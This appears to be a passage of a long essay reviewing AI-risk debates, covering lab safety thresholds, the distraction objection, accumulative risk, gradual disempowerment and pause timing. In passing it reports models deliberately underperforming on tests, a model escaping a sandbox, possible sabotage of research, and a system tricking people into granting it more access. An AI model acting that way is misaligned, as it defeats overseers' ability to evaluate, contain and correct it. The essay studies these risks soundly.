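Anthropic also dropped one of its thresholds for automated AI research. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy had two, and that a model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one, which requires a dramatic speed-up, such as a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic had promised that if a model crossed the lower threshold, it would make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, a model that could do a junior researcher's job without doubling the pace of progress would cross no research threshold. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a similar case for models that cross the remaining threshold. Dropping the lower threshold may have been reasonable, since a junior researcher's job is an odd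 measure of danger. But it also left the nearest research threshold further from the models that Anthropic was then building.

Under its old policy, Anthropic had a motive to find that a model fell just short of a higher threshold, because crossing it would have required very expensive mitigations or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic itself gave this as a reason for changing the policy. The temptation grows as a commitment demands more, and ambiguous tests make it easier to give in to. Anthropic reduced the temptation by demanding less of itself, including by dropping its implied commitment to pause. It could also have let someone else judge whether a model had crossed the threshold.

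The new policy also specifies mitigations only for the next level of abilities, while the old one specified them for two levels beyond current abilities. Anthropic made the change because it considers longer plans "overly rigid". The shorter plan is easier to keep up to date, but it gives up some of the advantage of deciding early, as a self-torturer would by planning only the next turn of the dial.

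### Fixed lines and flexible judgement

Some critics thought the thresholds were inadequate even before Anthropic changed them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' policies, in versions up to March 2025. All three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, but speak only for themselves. They compare AI development to walking into a minefield. In their view, most of the policies are designed to avoid mines that developers can already detect, do less to improve detection, and do almost nothing about mines that nobody can detect yet.

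They object partly because the policies treat a test result as a model's true ability. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask, or that the model deliberately did badly. The chance of missing something grows with the number of abilities tested. If a model has five dangerous abilities, and an independent test for each has a 90% chance of catching it, the chance of missing at least one is 41%.

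Collman and colleagues also doubt that developers test often enough. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows whether a smaller increase could push a model past a threshold. They also note that Anthropic removed an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A company that can't afford to pause is unlikely to do so, even at a clearly defined threshold.

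One proposal is for each developer to publish numbers for the total risk it expects to cause, the reliability of its mitigations and the risk it is willing to accept. If its estimate of the total risk exceeds the acceptable level, it should stop or explain why continuing is still worthwhile. Anthropic's risk reports do some of this, but they give ratings in words. The numbers would be rough guesses, and a developer could bias them in its own favour. But outsiders could dispute a figure of 1 in 1,000 more easily than a rating of "very low".

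Other people want governments to draw the lines. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio and his fellow AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, and to enforce them. The exact limits are still to be negotiated, but the campaign's examples include bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

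Some of these lines would be much easier to draw than others. Whether a government has let an AI system launch nuclear weapons is close to a yes-or-no question, so no long series of small steps leads up to it. A model's ability to copy itself is more like the heap. One model might succeed in 5% of attempts, the next in 20% and a third in 60%, and negotiators would have to choose a success rate as the cutoff.

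Microsoft prefers to describe its thresholds in words and leave room for judgement. In its framework, which METR quotes, Microsoft argues that this is more flexible across different models while people are still learning how to assess frontier AI. METR finds that two other AI developers, xAI and Magic, instead rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores in their policies.

Anthropic's experience with biology partly supports Microsoft's position. If Anthropic's policy had required a halt once a model passed the quick tests, the company would have had to stop even though it didn't think the results showed a high risk. A fixed limit can also miss danger, since a developer could release a model that scored 79% when the limit was 80%, even if other evidence about it was alarming. People who look at all the evidence can avoid both mistakes, but they can also find reasons to approve a model that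 their company badly wants to release.

A company could use a fixed score to decide who judges a model, and let those people decide whether to release it. For instance, any model that scored above 80% could go to outside experts with the power to block it. The exact limit would then matter less, because a harmless model that crossed it would be delayed rather than banned. The company would still have some reason to keep its models just below the limit, but less than if crossing it meant a ban.

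## Present harms and the charge of distraction

Most capability thresholds are for harms that haven't happened yet. Meanwhile, some people are already losing work, money or privacy because of AI, and critics object that the time spent on thresholds and timelines takes attention away from these people.

Their argument starts with limited attention. A legislature can hold only so many hearings in a year, and a regulator has only so many staff. A forecast that AI could end humanity within a decade is more gripping than a story about software that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, so it takes up time and money that could have gone to helping that person. AI companies gain from this, because rules for future systems cost them little today and the warnings make their products sound powerful. Even if the forecast is right, people whom AI harms now may get less help because of it.

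### How the objection has changed since 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media was reproducing oppression, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

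They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and shifted responsibility from the companies to their products. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce, and they wanted the people most affected, such as artists and gig workers, to have a say. They described the race as a series of decisions driven by profit, which regulation could change, and supporters of the escalation argument could agree with that.

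*Nature* made a similar argument in a June 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) summarises the editorial as arguing that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations, attracts investment, weakens calls for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

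Price and Connelly answered the editorial within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and *Big bang, low bar* followed in 2024. The second title sums up a common principle of risk management, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. The principle is a good reason not to ignore catastrophe, but it doesn't show that present harms get enough attention.

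Other critics were less dismissive of catastrophe. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks. The article argues that wealthy countries' fears can draw attention away from the suffering of poorer ones, and mentions that Kenya faced misinformation even before large language models.

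In 2023, critics who raised the objection usually also doubted what AI could do. Some still do. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) re-examines the argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. But AI's abilities are much harder to call imaginary now that public models can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

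More recent versions of the objection don't depend on such doubts. Mollick, for example, raises it while taking the risk of catastrophe seriously. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. They criticize institutions' priorities, and their criticism could be right even if every warning about superintelligence is also right.

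The charge of distraction combines several claims that need different evidence. Talk of catastrophe might make ordinary people worry less about present harms, it might draw money and laws away from those harms, or companies might promote it to escape regulation.

### Public concern

The best evidence about public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

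Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All the texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

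Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average ratings.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
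| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests, because about three or four of 69 tests would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance if none of the effects were real. After the correction, only the two effects on existential harm and the 0.18 increase for immediate harm remained significant. The headlines therefore made people more worried about catastrophe, and if they changed AI's perceived capability for immediate harm at all, they increased it.

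The result that best fits the distraction hypothesis is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which just missed significance after the correction. The fall is about 5% of the scale's range. Study 3, which had more participants, showed a small, non-significant rise instead. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. They also found that people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

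This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. By 2024, the control group had been hearing warnings about extinction for at least a year, so if those warnings had already distracted people, the experiment would not have detected the effect.

Rating harms also doesn't force people to choose between them. Someone can give both extinction and misinformation ten out of ten, while a legislator who is equally worried about both may have time for only one bill. The first two studies did ask people to rank risks, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on the ratings.

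The result does not settle the distraction claim, although *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats it as proof that the claim is untrue. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The review of anthropomorphism also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

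Warning about extinction may also be a poor way to get the public's attention. In *AI risk communication for public mobilization* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. If so, talk of catastrophe is unlikely to draw the public away from present harms, though it could still influence a small number of officials and donors.

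### Funding and law

Distraction from present harms could mean that they receive a smaller share of the money or a smaller amount. Suppose a government spends $10 million a year on present AI harms and nothing on catastrophic ones. After a year of alarming headlines, it raises the total to $30 million and puts $18 million of that into catastrophic risk. The share for present harms has fallen from 100% to 40%, but the amount has risen from $10 million to $12 million. A critic could call this distraction because the share fell, but people harmed by AI would be better off than before.

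Swoboda and colleagues examine four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk. Such talk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

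They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but say there could be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may help people now but do little to control a superintelligence.

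These examples show that politicians kept making rules about present harms, but not how many more they would have made if nobody had talked about extinction. The examples are also from 2024 or earlier, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Critics may not see the paper as neutral, since one of its seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

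The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide more recent evidence. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the AI industry's groups did poorly.

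The campaigns took place soon after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, so catastrophe was already a prominent subject. Jobs and electricity bills evidently stayed on the agenda anyway. Voters angry about present harms and groups worried about future ones may even have helped the same candidates.

But an election is a poor test. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups can also improve their record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. A better test will begin in January 2027, when the new Congress has to choose which AI bills to spend time on.

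### Motives

Others had complained before Lennard that talk of existential risk is convenient for executives. In 2023, Gebru asked why anyone should trust people who switched from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers while investing heavily in it. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that companies use such warnings to look responsible and deflect attention from the harm they are doing.

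Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would be a risky strategy, because frightened voters and politicians tend to want more regulation. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. The comparison is imperfect, because tobacco companies were denying the harm from cigarettes they already sold. A warning about a hypothetical cigarette of the distant future would have done their business much less harm.

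The companies' warnings in 2026 are harder to dismiss as merely a distraction, because the companies were also reporting problems with models they already had. In August, for instance, OpenAI paused some training to strengthen its security. But the companies could still benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

Many of the people who warn about extinction don't run AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, philanthropists and civil-society groups signed a well-known 2023 statement about it. Gebru and colleagues had already objected that many academics depend on Silicon Valley for money. Somebody could check whether researchers with industry funding are more likely to give such warnings, and whether companies that talk about extinction lobby against rules on privacy or working conditions.

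Even clear evidence of bad motives wouldn't settle whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning. Such evidence would be a reason to give companies less influence over the response, which is much of what Gebru and colleagues asked for.

### Present harms as steps toward catastrophe

Some writers think the choice between present harms and catastrophe is false, because the harms could help cause the catastrophe. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For example, if fake videos and articles left people unable to agree on basic facts, a government might fail to contain a pandemic it could otherwise have stopped.

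Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, develops this into a full alternative to the usual picture. In the decisive hypothesis, her name for the usual picture, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This resembles risk creep, except that the harms build up across society and not just from one model to the next.

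She explains the process with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one place spreads through the connections, and disturbances reinforce each other until the whole system passes a tipping point. For example, a government might use AI to watch its citizens more closely and respond to their resistance with still more surveillance, weakening its democratic institutions each time.

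Her main scenario is set in 2040 and combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then a cyberattack using AI shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable markets, people who no longer trust any source of information turn on each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together.

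Simple arithmetic shows how moderate harms could combine in this way. Suppose a country can recover from a huge cyberattack unless at least three of five systems, such as its banks, courts and news media, are already failing. If each has an independent 20% chance of failing, there is about a 6% chance that the country can't recover. If the chance for each system doubles to 40%, the chance that the country can't recover rises to about 32%, more than five times as high. (These figures are invented, and failures that spread from one system to another would probably make things worse.)

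Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but not that a collapse would be permanent, since the world recovered.

Her scenario also depends on an attack that blacks out three continents. That would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society, and attackers would probably need very capable AI to carry it out. If such attacks are the main danger, a government might do more good by protecting power grids than by reducing all the smaller, earlier harms. She notes that not every social harm has existential implications, so officials with limited time would still have to decide which ones do.

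Kasirzadeh compares the slow build-up to the story of a frog that stays in gradually heating water until it boils, though real frogs jump out. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, essentially objects that people might also act in time. In his view, Kasirzadeh describes feedback that makes each problem worse but leaves out feedback that could slow it, such as protests, strikes, new laws and changes in public attitudes.

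This is the strongest criticism of the scenario, but it is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's account allows for temporary recoveries, and her example of surveillance includes resistance, although that resistance only makes matters worse. The midterm campaigns are a small example of the kind of reaction Jedlička has in mind. He doesn't find such reactions entirely reassuring, since they could lead to serious conflict. He thinks fear of superintelligence might disrupt society before superintelligence exists.

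Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also has consequences for regulation. To prevent a sudden takeover, she recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she wants many regulators to watch different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. A government could take both approaches, though it would need to fund them both.

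### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including Krueger, describe a route to catastrophe that doesn't need an attack or a sudden collapse. They start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. They think people's votes and buying choices matter less than the fact that these systems have always needed people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas and customs need people to pass them on.

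If AI does all this work, the systems will have less reason to serve people. Oil-rich states show a mild version of the problem. A government funded by oil depends less on taxing its citizens and often gives them less say. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. It might also use AI for policing, and AI police would be less likely than human officers to refuse an order to fire on protesters.

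Each transfer of work to AI can be sensible for whoever makes it. Suppose a firm lets an AI system choose its suppliers and cuts its costs by 5%. Its competitors have to follow or charge more. Young people then see little point in learning the job, so a firm that later wanted human buyers might struggle to find any. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people may stop investing in such skills even before AI can replace them, because they expect it will.

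People could also get richer while losing influence. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. If that share began to shrink by 5% of its value each year while the economy grew by 8% a year, total wages would still rise by 2.6% a year, and most people might see little reason to complain. After twenty years, total wages would be about 67% higher, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about 22%. Someone or something other than workers would control most spending and most of the influence that goes with it.

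Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people lose influence without becoming poor. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live. At that point, people might no longer have the money, votes or economic leverage to change anything.

Governments could try to prevent this by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but people would then depend on the government instead of on employers. If the government no longer needed their work or taxes, it could cut the payments, and people couldn't strike in response. Companies could also use their growing wealth to persuade politicians and the public to let AI do more. Losing influence in one part of society could therefore make it harder for people to keep influence elsewhere.

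This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company could test every model thoroughly before release and find nothing wrong. This is a problem for the reassurance argument, which relies on people noticing failures while they are still small. A firm that replaces its staff and makes more money will probably see the change as a success.

The argument also undermines a common reply to fears about superintelligence, that people will have many chances to stop. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a 2023 version by Blake Richards and others, who argued that AI would need human workers until the economy was fully automated, and that humanity could reconsider at many points before then. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the economy may become automated without any one decision to automate it, because millions of firms would each automate a little more and no parliament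 would have to vote on the whole change.

Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues on much the same grounds as Kasirzadeh does. He thinks they project current trends forward and pay too little attention to people's ability to organise against those trends. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they answer that AI could weaken resistance by influencing culture and politics, and that countries which hold back may fall behind those that don't. This may be true late in the process, but today people can still vote, strike and pass laws. It is hard to say how long that will last, and Kulveit and colleagues give no date.

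Norway also complicates their comparison with oil states. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so it hasn't faced the more extreme situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Another difficulty is that AI systems might obey their owners. A few very rich people could then rule, which would be terrible for everyone else but would leave some humans in control. Gebru and colleagues were already worried about power in the hands of a few companies. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners could lose control, because AI systems may make decisions too quickly and in too much detail for anyone to supervise. How likely that is depends on whether people can build AI that reliably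 helps them check the work of other AI.

Kulveit and colleagues admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They suggest governments start by measuring it, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major business decisions that AI systems make. The choice of baseline would matter here too. In the wage example, the share never falls by more than three percentage points in a year, so a government that only compared each year with the one before could easily miss how much had changed overall.

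## Whether it matters how near dangerous AI is

Kulveit and colleagues warn about a trend without saying when it would become irreversible. Several advocates of a pause likewise warn of AI catastrophe without saying when it would happen, and add that knowing the date would change little.

### The case for ignoring the date

In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, complains about how much time people spend on forecasts. She thinks a good plan should already allow for increasingly powerful models, so a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile. She also finds it telling that forecasters almost never measure timelines by the actions people still have time to take.

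Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI think there is a strong chance that nobody will know when dangerous AI is coming until it is too late for countries to respond together. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. They grant that this would have been very valuable to know, but the government had to decide without it.

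Combined with Krueger's images of the fog and the worn brakes, the argument is roughly this:

1. The next step is already not worth its risk.
2. Stopping becomes harder with each step.
3. Nobody can tell beforehand which step is the last safe one.
4. So people should start stopping now, whatever the latest forecast says.

Premise 1 would be enough by itself, because if the next step isn't worth its risk, people shouldn't take it even if they could easily stop afterwards and knew exactly where the danger began. But judging the next step usually involves some idea of how near the danger is. If one of the next ten steps is fatal and nobody knows which, the next one carries a 10% risk, compared with 1% if the fatal step is among the next hundred. Elmore says the risk has been "too high and too close" since about 2023, and "too close" is a rough forecast. The podcast For Humanity says Krueger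 believes people have less than five years to change course, which is also a rough forecast.

The forecast can be very rough, though. Someone who would refuse any step with a risk above 0.1% doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

Premise 2 gives a reason to stop early even if the next step is worth taking by itself. Suppose a year of progress brings 1 unit of benefit and lowers a later halt's chance of success by 2 percentage points (the figures are invented). If a failed halt would do 100 units of harm, waiting a year adds 2 units of expected harm for 1 unit of benefit, so people should stop now whether the danger is five years away or twenty-five. If a failed halt would do 30 units of harm, waiting a year adds only 0.6 units. Waiting is then worthwhile while the danger is far away, and people need a forecast to know how long they can wait.

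When dangerous AI will arrive is therefore irrelevant only if our ability to stop AI development is weakening fast enough to outweigh the benefits of continuing, and nobody has measured how fast it is weakening. Some changes might even make stopping easier. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord suggests that mass unemployment could make slowing AI a vote-winner.

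Premise 3 mostly counts against people who want to stop at the last safe moment. In *Stop AI Now*, Krueger replies that their plan works only if they know when AI becomes too dangerous, stop before then, and keep anyone from removing their ability to stop in the meantime. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of being met, the plan has about a one-in-three chance of working.

### What a halt is worth at different times

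People have reasons for wanting to wait. *AI pause*, an essay that argues for pausing as soon as possible, lists four it often hears:

- Researchers would have more advanced AI to help with safety research during a later pause.
- The world may be willing to pause for only a few months in total, and shouldn't use them up early.
- If a pause came and no danger appeared, the public might turn against safety work.
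- Today's models aren't dangerous yet.

The essay questions all of this. Better models do help, but the benefit has to be large to make up for the risk of bad timing. Suppose a one-year halt would cut the total risk by 10% now and by 30% just before the dangerous step. With a one-in-three chance of timing the later halt correctly, its expected reduction is also about 10%. Anyone who thinks the odds are worse than that should prefer to halt now.

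It is less clear that willingness to pause runs out. Ord thinks a long halt could come to seem normal and become easier to maintain. He also thinks it could backfire, for example if companies kept accumulating chips and were ready to race when the halt ended.

However, a halt by one country would be temporary. Krueger expects a pause in the United States alone to last a few months, or a few years with luck, depending on how hard China is racing, how far behind it is and how much it relies on copying American companies. If China were nine months behind and could progress only half as fast without American models to copy, it would catch up in eighteen months. Krueger doubts people would have solved the problem by then. Timing matters more for a short halt than for a long one, so his preference for an international agreement fits his lack of interest in dates.

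Early steps may also be worth taking. A halt in 2023 would have deprived people of everything they have gained from newer models, and there has been no catastrophe since then. This doesn't prove that the steps were worth their risk, because a bad gamble can still turn out well. But someone who thinks the risk in 2023 was tiny can consistently oppose a halt then and support one now.

Warnings can come too early, too. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because many journalists reported *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and others, as a precise prediction.

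An argument from the trend names no year, so it is safer from this kind of embarrassment. But a campaigner who says each new model is too dangerous to build may still lose credibility if model after model comes out without a disaster. Elmore's critics replied that forecasts have also done some good by bringing AI to the attention of people in government who would otherwise have been busy with other problems. Elmore thinks forecasts tend to cause panic and invite quibbling over details.

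### How long preparation takes

The same forecast can be a reason to act now or a reason to wait, depending on how long it takes to act. Imagine that the chance of dangerous AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, starts at 1% and doubles annually. Its arrival would cost 40 units. A law could prevent it entirely, but would cost 2 units in lost benefits for every year in force. (All these numbers are invented.)

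| Year from now | Chance of arrival | Expected loss without the law | Cost of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 8% | 3.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 16% | 6.4 | 2 |

The law becomes worth having at the start of the fourth year, three years from now. If it takes three years to pass and put into effect, legislators have to begin today. If it takes three months, they can wait two years and nine months and use that time to find out whether the trend continues.

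Forecast errors matter more for the slow law than for the three-month law. If the danger comes a year earlier than forecast, the slow law will be a year late even if legislators begin today, for a net loss of 1.2 units. If the danger comes a year later than forecast, the law will be a year early, and the loss is only 0.4 units. With these numbers, a legislator who can't tell which error is more likely should begin a little earlier than the forecast seems to require. Legislators with a three-month law can correct either error if they notice it in time.

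An international halt would probably resemble the slow law. Krueger expects each stage of reaching an agreement to take time, "quite likely a lot of time", and officials would also have to work out how to check that other countries were complying. His case for starting negotiations now is therefore quite strong even if dangerous AI is several years away. It is a weaker case for halting AI development now, because negotiators can begin while companies are still building models.

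In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) retells a similar point made by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who wants to wait should have a schedule of what they will do and when, and that without one they are probably just procrastinating.

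### Why AGI may not be a milestone

Both sides have so far assumed that AI is approaching some dangerous point, but the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that there is one. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon. The explosion was unmistakable, and the weapon changed world politics almost at once. People use at least twenty definitions of AGI and related ideas, so if a company announced that it had built AGI, others could dispute it. Even if everyone agreed, Kapoor and Narayanan think the announcement would have no immediate consequences.

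One reason is that a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Firms have to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adjust the law. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity, which still transformed the world.

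Their other reason is a distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. Power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on the access people allow it. A model might be able to run a power station, but it lacks the power to do so until someone connects it to one. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that there is no level of capability at which keeping AI under human control becomes infeasible.

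They thus agree with Elmore that the date of AGI should change few plans, but for almost the opposite reason. Elmore thinks the danger is already close enough to act on, whereas they think nothing in particular happens on that date.

Krueger would not find this distinction reassuring, because a capable system could use the little influence it has to get more. For instance, it could pay people to give it a robot body or a better memory, or trick them into doing so. The incidents of 2026 partly support him. Claude models reached real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a test, and OpenAI's long-running model found a way out of a sandbox on its own. Nobody had decided to give the models that much access in either case. But people regained control afterwards, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect.

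Vague thresholds can still be useful for planning. Ord imagines hikers looking up at a mountain that rises into a cloud. They can't say exactly when they enter the cloud, because the mist thickens gradually, but they are right to rope themselves together before they reach it. Ord thinks terms like AGI are useful from a distance and become less useful as AI gets close to what they describe. By 2026, he thought it was already debatable whether AI had crossed such a threshold.

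### Human and organisational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the view for a time of much faster progress. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society.

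Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Some people ignore this obstacle, and others treat it as the end of the discussion. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether the trials could be made faster. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. They also want more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

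This makes how long institutions take to change more important than when AGI arrives. If a regulator needs five years to change how it tests drugs, it has good reason to start now whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2038.

Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more reliably than the harms. A hospital may have to retrain thousands of people before it gains much from a new model, while an attacker can use the model on the day it comes out. AI companies also give new models important work before releasing them, so a model could sabotage its own developer's research long before it changed the rest of the economy.

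AI could also improve faster than people adapt to it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts the time between AI that could handle 90% of knowledge work and AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 50% chance that this takes less than four years and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten. On this forecast, much stronger AI would probably arrive while firms were still learning to use the earlier kind, so slow adoption would protect them less than it did with electricity.

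Kapoor and Narayanan think the date of AGI is unimportant, but they want early warning of AI that could improve itself without people. They see this as one possible exception to gradual change, because progress might speed up enough to cause some sudden effects. The organisation they founded with Bommasani plans to test for this regularly by giving AI agents long, open-ended research tasks. In its first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced.

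### Forecasts and the missing alarm

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive still differ widely, but the dates are much closer than they used to be. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls the debate before ChatGPT. People with "short" timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might be only ten or twenty years away, so the world should start preparing. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty years and considered preparation a waste of time. Toner thinks both positions made sense then. According to Ord, many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. Anyone who accepted the old argument for preparing should therefore accept it now, whichever side's forecast they believe.

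Ord cites Kokotajlo's median forecast of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In July 2026, Ord's own median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range ran from about three years away to more than a hundred.

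Some of this disagreement is about definitions. In a survey that Yudkowsky describes, AI researchers gave even odds that within 44 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the even-odds estimate was 121 years.

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argues that no clear sign will ever settle how near dangerous AI is. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Five of the eight groups of three students failed to react. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He argues that signs of dangerous AI will be more like smoke, because people can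 always argue about what they mean.

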